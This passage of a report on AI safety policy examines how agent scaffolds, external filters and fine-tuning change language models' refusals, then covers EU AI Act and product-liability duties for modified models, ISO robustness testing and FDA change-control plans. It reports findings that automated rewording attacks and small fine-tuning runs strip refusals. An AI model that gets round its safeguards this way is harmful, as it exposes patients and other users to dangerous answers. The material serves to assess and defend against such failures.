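A scaffold can change both what a model can do and how safely it behaves. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* reports that putting one model inside DrugAgent, a scaffold for scientific work, lowered its accuracy on science questions by 34 percentage points and raised the success rate of harmful requests by 70 points. A scaffold can therefore make a model less safe even when it also makes the model less capable. A scaffold that helps an agent finish harmless tasks could also help it finish harmful ones, so a safety test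 that uses a weaker scaffold might underestimate the danger.

Refusals can change just as much. In the same study, GPT-5.5 refused 80% of harmful requests when an automated attack kept rewording them. It refused 6% and 8% inside two other science agents, and the attack's success rate rose from 2% to 60% in both. Each figure comes from one run of 50 requests, but the changes are too large to be due to chance.

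Fewer refusals don't always mean more harm, however. GPT-6-Luna refused 46.0% of harmful requests put to it directly and gave harmful answers to 2.7%. Inside DrugAgent, it refused only 8.7%, yet harmful answers fell slightly to 1.3%. Refusal rates alone would have made the agent look much less safe than the model.

A scaffold can also make a model refuse more harmful tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) added a safety check to the agent loop and made refusal an action the agent could choose. GPT-4o and GPT-5 went from refusing no harmful tasks to refusing over 90%, and they still completed 93% and 99% of harmless ones. The starting rate was zero partly because the original scaffold had no refusal mechanism. Even so, the result suggests that models lose some of their safety as agents because of the scaffold's design, which a deployer can change without touching the weights.

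### Filters outside the model

Deployers can also put filters around a model. An input filter checks requests before the model receives them, and an output filter checks replies or tool calls before they take effect. If an output filter catches a share k of the model's harmful outputs, then:

**failure rate of the system = failure rate of the model × (1 − k)**

If 10% of a model's outputs are failures and a filter catches 90% of them, failures that get through make up 1% of all outputs. Fine-tuning the model doesn't alter the filter, so a claim about the whole system could survive a change that makes the model much less safe. But the share of failures the filter catches can change too, for instance if the fine-tuned model phrases harmful answers in a way that the filter doesn't recognise.

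Nawal and colleagues tested several filters based on Llama Guard 3. With an output filter, 5.1% of their web-fetching agents' replies were still harmful, compared with 3.6% for the same models without retrieval. The filter had a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%. The test used harmful requests, so the clinic might see fewer false alarms with ordinary patients, but it would have to measure the rate.

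The filter flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled a harmful act when it checked web pages in advance. When it checked the request and the page together, it stopped 86.1% of harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. The 86.1% rate fell to 35.0% when a neutral request to summarise the page replaced the harmful request. The filter was mostly reacting to the user's stated purpose, which a careful attacker can hide.

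A deployer can also restrict what the tools will do. Cartagena and Teixeira tested software that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the results. With a neutral prompt, it reduced leaks in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. Because the models behaved much as before, removing the software would bring the leaks back.

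A safety report has to state which filters were active. Kumar and colleagues reported that they turned off Gemini's safety filter for the part of their study that used harmful tasks reworded by people. In that part, the Gemini 1.5 browser agent attempted 65 of the 100 tasks.

That figure is for the agent without one of its safeguards, so it isn't an estimate for a service that keeps the filter on. It also doesn't show how many of the tasks the filter would have stopped. Likewise, a good result from a provider's public service with every filter running wouldn't show that the model is safe without them.

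That second mistake matters most to customers who host a model themselves. They get the refusal training with the weights, but the input and output filters stay on the provider's servers. A clinic that downloads a model can run an open-weight filter such as Llama Guard, but it has to choose, test and maintain the filter itself.

The clinic controls its own tools whether or not it hosts the model. For example, it could set up its prescription system to hold every request, whichever model sent it, until a staff member approves it.

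## Who answers for a modified model under EU law

Holding every prescription request for approval might prevent an accident, but it doesn't settle who is responsible if one happens. European Union law sets out when someone who changes a model takes on the duties of the company that made it. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has one test for models and another for finished systems that it classes as high-risk. The new Product Liability Directive has a third test, for compensation claims, so a firm can be responsible under one test but not another.

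The Act's term for a foundation model is "general-purpose AI model". Its "provider" is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Someone who modifies a model can therefore become a provider too.

### When fine-tuning makes a firm a provider

The Act does not specify how large a change has to be before the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model. In July 2025, the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under these guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale risk from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point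 operations (single arithmetic steps).

The Commission added a number that is easier to check. As a rough guide, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fallback instead:

- a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk
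- a third of 10²³ operations (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model

Most models in each group used more computation than the figure that defines the group, so the fallback figures are normally stricter than the real threshold, and a firm gains nothing by not asking how much computation the original model used.

Even a modifier that passes the threshold has limited duties. It must document the modification but not the whole model, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

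The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The test does not seem to have changed since July 2025. The European Commission's page for the guidelines is dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, describes the same 10²³ criterion, although it gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models.

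### The threshold for an ordinary fine-tuning job

The Commission's guidelines include a formula for estimating the computation used to train a typical language model:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights.

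Suppose the clinic's supplier starts from a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figures for Llama 3.1 8B. The supplier then trains all the weights for one epoch on its own dataset of 5 million tokens.

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold (one third) | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fallback if the original figure is unknown | about 700 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
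| Threshold in the Commission's April 2025 draft | about 60 billion | 3 × 10²¹ |
| The supplier's fine-tuning | 5 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

The supplier's job uses a millionth of the computation that would make it a provider, and LoRA would use even less. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes the draft threshold, which was a fixed number of operations for any model without systemic risk. The supplier would have fallen below that threshold too, by a factor of about 12,500. The Commission made the final threshold relative because training on the same data takes more computation with a larger model, and it wanted to treat modifiers of large and small models equally.

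When the Commission estimates the total computation behind a merged model, it counts the computation used to train all the weights that went into it. It is unclear from the guidelines whether the same rule applies to modifications. If it does, someone could merge two large models on an office computer and become a provider without doing any training.

Hosted fine-tuning also raises the question of who made the change. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. If the original provider runs the training and keeps the weights, it might count as the modifier, even though the customer chose the data. Under the guidelines, changes that a provider makes to its own model after release never create a new model. They are part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider has to keep its documentation up to date.

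### Why the Commission set the threshold so high

The obvious criticism is that the amount of computation used to modify a model doesn't show how much safety it loses. In 2023, fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, whereas training on trillions of harmless tokens might leave a model just as cautious as before. The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and doesn't suggest that it measures refusals.

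Dropping the numerical threshold wouldn't solve this problem. Under the Commission's underlying test, the clinic's supplier would probably not become a provider even if its fine-tuning removed every refusal. A small model that stops refusing is as general as before and roughly as capable, and it doesn't count as having systemic risk because only the most advanced models do.

It is less clear whether someone who removes the refusals from a model with systemic risk becomes its provider. Doing so might significantly change the risk the model poses, and the one-third figure is only a guide. But the European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computation.

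The Commission chose this approach because it wants firms to be able to build on existing models without heavy paperwork, using a criterion that small firms can check. It also expects a modification above the threshold to involve a lot of new data, which matters for the copyright policy and the data summary. These are good reasons when applied to the duties for ordinary models, which mostly concern documents and data. The Commission adds that few modifications may currently pass the threshold, and that it may change its approach as modifiers use more computation.

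According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission's AI Office assumed in April 2025 that no downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk. Given the evidence on refusals, that assumption looks wrong if the risk depends on whether the model refuses. It makes more sense if the original assessment already ignores refusals, and the Commission does ignore them when it decides which models have systemic risk, so a provider can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards.

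The guidelines also justify placing duties on those who make large modifications by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider can be expected to foresee the effects of smaller changes. If so, the original provider's risk assessment should cover the possibility that someone removes a very advanced model's refusals with little compute, though the guidelines don't state this directly.

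The EU has written something close to a robustness claim into law for one kind of content. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system isn't meant for this can still break the ban if the system foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation lists refusal training as one such safeguard. The safeguards must allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification".

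In the notation of the first section, that phrase limits W, the class of weight changes under which the claim has to hold. It is unclear whether fine-tuning that costs less than a dollar counts as significant. A court could consider it minor because it takes so little effort, or major because it changes the model's behaviour so much.

### Rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's strictest robustness rules apply to finished systems with a high-risk use, not to models. Article 15 requires such a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. It must also resist attempts by outsiders to manipulate its inputs or training data. A refusal score for the underlying model is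 therefore not enough to show that the system meets Article 15.

Under Article 25, someone else takes over as the provider of a high-risk system if they:

- put their own name or trademark on it
- substantially modify it, and it remains high-risk
- change the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

These conditions apply regardless of how much computation the modification used. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in its conformity assessment (the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements), and if it affects compliance with those requirements or changes the purpose the provider assessed. Suppose a hospital buys an approved diagnostic system and fine-tunes it on a few thousand of its own records. If the provider had not planned for that and the system became less robust, the hospital would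 be the new provider, even though the fine-tuning used very little computation.

A deployer can also become a provider without changing the weights, by giving a system a high-risk purpose. The Act treats emergency triage of patients as a high-risk use, so a hospital would become a provider if it used a system prompt to make a general office assistant sort emergency patients by urgency.

The clinic would probably count as the provider of the assistant, because it bought a fine-tuned model and added the instructions, leaflets and booking system itself. The definition of a provider covers organisations that develop a system and put it into service for their own use. If the supplier had sold the complete assistant under its own name, the supplier would be the provider and the clinic the deployer.

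Whether the assistant is high-risk depends mainly on medical-device law. An AI system that is a medical device is high-risk if it needs an outside conformity assessment. Software that only books appointments is unlikely to be a device. Software that tells a particular patient how many tablets she can take could well be one, and software that informs decisions about treatment generally needs an outside assessment. An exception for some devices that health institutions make for their own use could change the answer.

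The Omnibus delayed most of these rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Bans on systems that generate the sexual material described above | 2 December 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
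| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under product law, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply to its type, it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. This gives a company a reason to put off changes, possibly including ones that would make the system safer.

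The rules for medical devices could also become lighter. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection. It can then limit the matching duties under the AI Act, including those in Articles 15 and 25.

### What a provider has to tell the firms that use its model

A firm that becomes responsible for a model it didn't train needs to know how the original behaved. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare two sets of documents. The first, which authorities can request, must describe how the provider tested the model and the results. The second is for firms that plan to build the model into their own systems. According to the European Commission's published answers, it covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration requirements and training data.

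The second list doesn't include refusal rates or how they change after fine-tuning. The documents are supposed to help firms understand a model's limitations, so one could argue that they should cover a known tendency to refuse less after fine-tuning. But the Act explicitly requires test results only in the set for the authorities. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either set, unless the model has systemic risk.

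Fine-tuning can also leave the clinic with no legal right to documentation of the model it actually uses. The original provider's documents describe the model before fine-tuning. The clinic's supplier stayed far below the one-third threshold, so it isn't a provider of a general-purpose model and doesn't owe the clinic any documents under these rules.

The high-risk rules partly close this gap. Article 25, as rewritten in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026; official text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI model for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open-source. The clinic could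 use this rule to ask its supplier for refusal rates before and after fine-tuning. But the rule only covers high-risk systems, and for medical devices it doesn't apply until August 2028.

When a new provider takes over a finished system, the original provider must cooperate by handing over relevant documents, allowing access for testing, and reporting known limitations and "failure modes". This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a company to warn others that its safeguards may not survive a change. However, the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

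The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 gives providers another reason to exclude high-risk uses. According to Mayer Brown, a provider that presents its system as suitable for almost anything, without excluding those uses, will be treated as intending them. Excluding them keeps the provider outside the high-risk rules and means it does not have to help anyone who ignores the exclusion. The hospital that turned an office assistant into a triage tool would then have to comply without the original provider's help.

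### Product liability from December 2026

The AI Act lets authorities supervise and fine companies, but it gives an injured patient no right to compensation. That right comes partly from the Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 law. The new directive makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of damage caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. These include death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. The Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so the one-third threshold is no defence to these claims.

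Software counts as a product under the new directive, including AI software that runs on a remote server. Lawyers disagreed about whether it was one under the 1985 law. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, given how people can be expected to use it.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product-safety rules define a substantial modification, that definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

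1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Fine-tuning that turns a general chat model into a medical one and makes it much less likely to refuse dangerous requests could easily meet the second condition. The first is harder to meet because developers of open-weight models expect people to fine-tune them, often for medicine, so a modifier could argue that the developer had foreseen the change. A developer with a thorough risk assessment might then find it harder to shift liability to the modifier than one that never considered fine-tuning.

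A modification is also within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A licence that expressly allows people to modify a model might count as consent, though merely making a change technically possible does not. In that case, the developer could remain liable for defects that a modifier introduced. A hosted fine-tuning service looks like an even clearer case, because the provider carries out the modification itself. The directive doesn't yet cover any product, so no court has ruled on these questions.

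The makers of components can be liable too, if a defective component makes the finished product defective. A model inside an assistant would probably count as a component. Its maker has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, or if the defect probably didn't exist when the component went on the market. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects.

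### If the clinic's patient is harmed

Suppose that in 2029, the patient asks the assistant how many tablets she can take, follows its wrong answer and suffers liver damage. The defendants would probably first argue that the assistant gave her information, which isn't a product. In 2021, in a case against the Austrian publisher Krone, the Court of Justice held that printing dangerous health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The patient could reply that the assistant is software, which is a product, and that it produced the advice it gave her, while the newspaper only carried advice. Her argument seems stronger, but the directive doesn't settle the point.

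The clinic could count as a manufacturer, since the directive covers organisations that develop a product for their own use. Even if the clinic isn't one, the patient may have a claim against it under national rules on medical negligence. Such a claim would depend on whether the clinic was careless, so it would matter whether the clinic had tested the assistant with its own leaflets and protocols.

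The supplier sold a model that it had changed, so it could be liable as the maker of a component or as a substantial modifier. Modifiers have a defence if the defect is in a part of the product that their modification didn't affect. For example, a garage that fits new seats to a car could use this defence if the brakes fail. A firm that fine-tunes a model will find the defence much harder to use, because even a small LoRA update can affect any answer the model gives. The defence is more useful to a company that only connects a booking tool to the model.

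The original developer would argue that its model was safe at release. A paired comparison with the fine-tuned version could support or undermine that argument. If the original model gives the same dangerous answer in the clinic's configuration, the fine-tuning probably didn't cause the defect. If only the fine-tuned version gives that answer, and does so repeatedly, the supplier will find it harder to deny responsibility.

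The patient doesn't have to work all this out before she sues, because if several companies are liable for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from any of them. The companies can then settle who pays what among themselves. She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

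Her claim against the developer might still fail because of when the model was released. The old law may still cover a model that went on the market in 2024, before the directive applied. The supplier's fine-tuned version would fall under the directive if it went on sale after 9 December 2026.

### What a licence can shift

Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024), which covers the kind of model in this example, places nearly all the risk on the user. Meta provides no warranty, and the user alone is responsible for deciding whether the model is suitable. The user also agrees to compensate Meta for third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model. These terms apply whether or not the user fine-tunes the model.

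The licence can't stop the patient from suing Meta. Under the directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, and she never agreed to the licence anyway. But if she won, Meta could try to recover the money from the clinic's supplier, as long as the relevant national law enforced that part of the licence. A small supplier could end up paying for a defect that was in the model before the supplier started working on it.

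The licence also affects what Meta has to disclose. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta, and the Commission's guidelines give user limits as an example of terms that stop a licence from counting as free and open-source. Llama 3.1 therefore doesn't seem to qualify for the exemption from documentation duties. Because the model was already on the market in August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply.

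### Where the burden should fall

One argument for placing more of the burden on original providers is that they can foresee that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They invite customers to fine-tune their models, and research on lost refusals has been public since 2023. They also know how they trained the model to refuse, which a modifier usually can't find out. Finally, they can spread the cost of testing. If a thousand firms fine-tune the same model, one study by the provider of how much the model's refusals weaken could help all of them.

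While the EU was still negotiating the Act, the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, argued in *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act* (2023) that developers shouldn't be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. It reasoned that the firms that use their models lack the resources and access to deal with every risk. Meta's licence is close to this kind of disclaimer. Tech Against Terrorism uses similar reasoning when it calls for developers to test how well their own safeguards resist removal.

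Large developers have tended to take the other side. TIME reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) that Microsoft and Google wanted the Act's strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, not on those that build general-purpose models. OpenAI had told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. These companies had an obvious interest in the outcome, but their argument has merit. The modifier chose the data and the training settings, and the deployer knows who will use the system and what could go wrong. The original provider of an open-weight model may not know that a derivative exists. The FDA's focus on the finished device is consistent with this argument.

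In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. For fine-tuned models, who that is depends on the precaution. The provider can most cheaply measure how its model responds to common training settings and warn customers about the results, but it can't test every derivative or promise that refusals will survive fine-tuning. The modifier can test the finished model before selling it, and the deployer can test it again with its own documents and tools.

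That division only works if each party tells the next what it found. Henderson and colleagues' school app developer wouldn't know to run a test unless the provider had warned them. The EU's high-risk rules require some of this communication, but they will never cover most ordinary chatbots and won't cover medical devices until August 2028. Until then, the clinic's best option is to require the tests in its contract with the supplier.

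Making providers liable for every derivative would also discourage them from releasing open-weight models, since they can't recall a copy or stop anyone from changing it. Supporters of open models see that as a serious drawback, because clinics that must keep patient records on their own computers depend on such models. But if providers were completely exempt, they would have little financial reason to find out how quickly their models' refusals disappear after fine-tuning.

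## Testing a fixed model when the model will change

A model tested to meet a law or a contract may have different weights or instructions a month later. The main international standards on robustness mostly assume a fixed network.

### What ISO/IEC 24029 assesses

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, the type of AI that includes language models. Part 1, a technical report (ISO, 2021), surveys existing methods. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which try to prove that a network has a property. Part 3, still a draft, covers statistical methods. Its text is dated 8 December 2025 (ISO, 2025), and voting on it closed on 28 April 2026. A proposed Part 5 would apply the methods to other AI algorithms.

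In this series, robustness means maintaining a level of performance when conditions vary. The variations are mostly in the input, such as poor light in a photograph, background noise in a recording or a typing error. In the notation of the first section, the tester varies x and holds w fixed.

In a formal assessment, the tester describes the network and the requirement mathematically, then runs a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. For example, the tester could ask whether changing one pixel in a photograph of a car can change the network's label. ISO describes the answer as "either true or false for a given neural network and image". A proof about one photograph does not cover other photographs or a network with different weights.

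The draft of Part 3 deals with change more directly. If the weights stay fixed in use, the organisation must regularly collect representative data and check the network against the original thresholds. If the network keeps learning, the organisation must assess the updated version on both old and new data. A re-evaluation must repeat the original verification. Even a change in numerical precision, often made to cut the cost of running a model, calls for a check.

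ISO deals with changed weights by having the organisation test again. This works well for a company that controls a network throughout its life, but less well for a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model once and sells the result, because that firm may not have the provider's thresholds, test data or results.

### A certificate for a two-number classifier

For a very simple model, a proof is easy to write out, and it shows exactly what a change to the weights does. Suppose that a classifier takes two numbers, multiplies them by the weights 3 and 4, adds a bias of −5, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. For the input (2, 1):

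**score = 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 − 5 = 5**

**distance to the nearest "no" = score / length of the weights = 5 / √(3² + 4²) = 1**

An input change of length r lowers the score by at most 5r, and by that much only when it points directly against the weights. So no change shorter than 1 can flip the answer. This is a robustness certificate, and it covers infinitely many untested inputs.

Now suppose tuning moves the bias to −8. The score falls to 2 and the distance falls to 2 / 5 = 0.4, so the old certificate is false. For instance, the input (1.5, 0.4) is about 0.78 away from (2, 1), and tuning lowers its score from 1.1 to −1.9. But the answer for (2, 1) is still "yes", so someone who only repeated the original test would find nothing wrong.

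A certificate can survive tuning if someone limits the tuning in advance. Suppose that the weights may change by a length of at most 0.5 and the bias by at most 1. The weight change can lower the score by at most 0.5 times the length of the input, which is √5:

**lowest possible score = 5 − 0.5 × √5 − 1 ≈ 2.88**

**greatest possible length of the weights = 5 + 0.5 = 5.5**

**guaranteed distance = 2.88 / 5.5 ≈ 0.52**

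This is a small example of the kind of claim the clinic wants, one that holds for every w′ in a class W. The guarantee is about half as strong as the original, partly because the calculation cautiously combines the lowest score with the longest weight vector, and no single change produces both. An exact search over the permitted changes gives a distance of about 0.63.

### Why refusals have no such certificate

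ISO considers formal methods applicable to all types of neural network but acknowledges that they can have scaling problems. A disturbance goes through one multiplication in the classifier but through dozens of layers in a language model, and a proof has to allow for the worst case at each layer. If each of 32 layers could enlarge a disturbance by a factor of up to 1.5 (an invented figure), multiplying the limits would give 1.5³², or about 430,000. The real effect is probably far smaller, but a bound that loose can't show whether the model will refuse.

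The inputs are also harder to describe. Sentences, unlike numbers, have no natural distance between them. If the clinic's patient asks how many tablets would be fatal instead of how many would be safe, that one word changes the whole meaning of her question. ISO notes that there are infinitely many valid English sentences, and that words are not numerical attributes like the brightness of a pixel.

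A proof would also need a mathematical definition of a harmful reply, which nobody has. A tester could use a safety judge's verdicts as the definition, but the proof would then be about the judge's labels, including the wrong ones.

Even if someone solved these problems, the permitted weight changes would have to be small enough for the proof to hold and large enough for useful fine-tuning. Such a range may not exist for refusals, since in 2023 five weight updates on harmful examples raised Llama 2's harmful-response rate from 0.3% to 50%.

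Testers of language models therefore have to rely on statistics. ISO's draft of Part 3 describes statistical methods based on sampling as "not sound", meaning they can find failures but can't prove that none remain. For systems that act over many steps, ISO recommends these methods in the draft only if the range of possible outputs is small enough, and the range is enormous for an assistant that writes free text and calls tools.

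### Four ways to assess a model that will change

Without a proof, a tester can choose among four approaches, which differ in who can carry them out and what that party needs to know.

| Approach | Who can carry it out | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the claim to the tested configuration | The provider | Nothing for the test itself, but customers need an exact record of what the provider tested |
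| Test the worst case over a declared class of changes | The provider, or anyone with the weights of an open-weight model | From modifiers: the kinds of data, languages and training settings they use |
| Re-test each derivative | The modifier for the weights, the deployer for the finished system | From the provider: the test requests, judge, scoring rules and original results. From the modifier: its own results and the prompt template it used |
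| Approve a plan of permitted changes | The modifier or device maker writes the plan, and a regulator or customer approves it | From the provider: notice of changes to the foundation model. From deployers: reports of failures in use |

Limiting a robustness claim to the system that was tested is easy and honest. But a deployer can rely on such a claim only if it can confirm that it runs the same system, which is difficult with a hosted model. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. To make a limited claim useful, a provider would need to give each version a fixed name and keep that version available.

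Testing a class of changes is more informative. Calculation gave the worst case for the classifier, but with a language model a tester has to search for it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A better search could always find something worse.

A provider that hosts fine-tuning could also make a weaker claim about most changes rather than all of them. Suppose it tests the models from 59 randomly chosen customer jobs, and all of them meet the limit. If 5% or more of all customer jobs produced a model over the limit, the probability of finding none in 59 would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The provider could then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of jobs break the limit, assuming its test judges each model correctly. The provider of an open-weight model can't draw this sample because it doesn't see most of the fine-tuning.

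A particular customer can't learn from either approach how robust its own model is. Someone has to test the derivative itself, and Seth and colleagues argue that the firm that fine-tuned it is usually best placed to do so.

### What re-testing costs

As the first section explained, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes at least 299 independent trials without a failure. One failure in a test of that size makes the result inconclusive. A tester who decides beforehand to allow one failure needs 473 trials, or 628 to allow two.

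A model with a failure rate below the limit can easily fail the 299-trial version. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance (0.995²⁹⁹) of finishing without a failure. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A supplier therefore needs either a model with a failure rate well below the limit or a larger test. It can't repeat the test until the model passes, because a model with a true rate of 1% passes about one attempt in twenty.

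Each configuration needs its own trials. If the clinic's supplier offers its model in English and Portuguese, with two system prompts, and with or without retrieved documents, there are eight configurations to test. That requires 2,392 replies for every new version, or 9,568 a year if the supplier updates the model every three months. A computer can generate that many replies quickly, but writing suitable requests and having people check the judge's labels take more work, particularly after fine-tuning has changed how the replies look.

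The trials also have to be independent, and rewording a request does not create a fully independent trial. Kaplan had another language model write six versions of most of his questions, and he treats each group of six as one unit. Suppose a tester asks 50 questions in six wordings each, and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure). By a standard approximation, the 300 replies carry as much information as 300 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 86 independent ones. Finding no failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 3.4%.

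A pass applies only to the kinds of input tested. If all 299 requests are in English and none mentions medicines, the result does not show how the model would respond to a Portuguese-speaking patient who asks about an overdose. In the draft of Part 3, ISO requires test data that represent the intended use as completely as possible, and advises keeping their content independent of the training data where practical. A supplier that adds safety examples to its training data should therefore use different requests in the test.

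The draft also requires testers to examine disturbances both separately and in meaningful combinations. Applied to language models, this would mean testing the fine-tuned weights and the new system prompt together as well as separately. In the experiments with Llama 2, the combined result was not the sum of the separate results.

### Change control plans for medical devices

Device makers in the United States can get approval for some changes before they make them. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker includes a plan describing the changes in its application to sell the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA issued this guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It is not binding, and it covers AI-enabled devices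 in general.

A plan has three parts, according to FDA slides. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the guidance calls for a limited number of changes, each with a specific description and performance specifications. A summary in the National Law Review lists what the protocol must cover. The examples in the last column are invented and assume that the clinic's assistant counts as a device, which is uncertain.

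| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for the clinic's supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker intends to make | Fine-tune every three months on up to 5,000 new outpatient questions, with the same method and settings and no new languages |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update | Screen the data, test the new version on harmful and harmless questions, and release it only if both results meet limits fixed in the plan |
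| Impact assessment | The effects of the changes | Better answers about new medicines, with a risk of too few refusals or too many |

The description defines W and C from the first section, and the protocol specifies how to check each new member of the class before anyone uses it. The maker has to commit to a test and a limit before it knows the result, but it doesn't have to predict how much fine-tuning will weaken refusals, which nobody can do reliably. ISO's draft of Part 3 also requires testers to set their thresholds before the assessment. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to excuse a model that narrowly fails.

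With a plan, the developer can skip a regulatory submission but must still do the testing. If the test in the protocol is weak, the FDA has approved a series of weakly tested models. The arrangement therefore depends on whether the reviewers know what a refusal test can miss.

The supplier also can't describe changes that someone else will make. If the device uses a hosted model and the provider updates the weights, the device changes in a way the plan may not cover. The supplier would need advance notice and enough time to run its protocol on the new version while still using the old one. Downloaded weights avoid this problem because the supplier decides when to replace them.

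Firms outside medicine could put the same three parts into a contract, with the customer taking the regulator's role. EU law gives them some reason to plan changes in advance, because a change that the original provider foresaw in its conformity assessment is less likely to count as a substantial modification.

### A calibrated test of drift

A customer often wants to know only whether the latest change made the model worse, not its exact failure rate. In October 2026, Kaplan proposed a test for this, based on how laboratories check a weighing scale. The tester asks the model the same questions before and after the change, and a classifier labels each reply as acceptable or not. Drift is the difference between the two rates of acceptable replies, in percentage points.

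Before trusting a result, the tester compares two sets of replies from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Across 40 versions of two small open-weight models, the two sets typically differed by about three points on one group of questions. The 95% interval excluded zero in only two of the 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce. Without such a check, a two-point change reported from a test like this may be noise.

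The tester also calculates the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions. When the test finds no drift, the tester reports how large a drift it could have missed.

To check that the test responds to real changes, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. One set of questions measured self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources and access its task doesn't require. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason at length before it answers. Drift is relative to a version trained only on correct advice.

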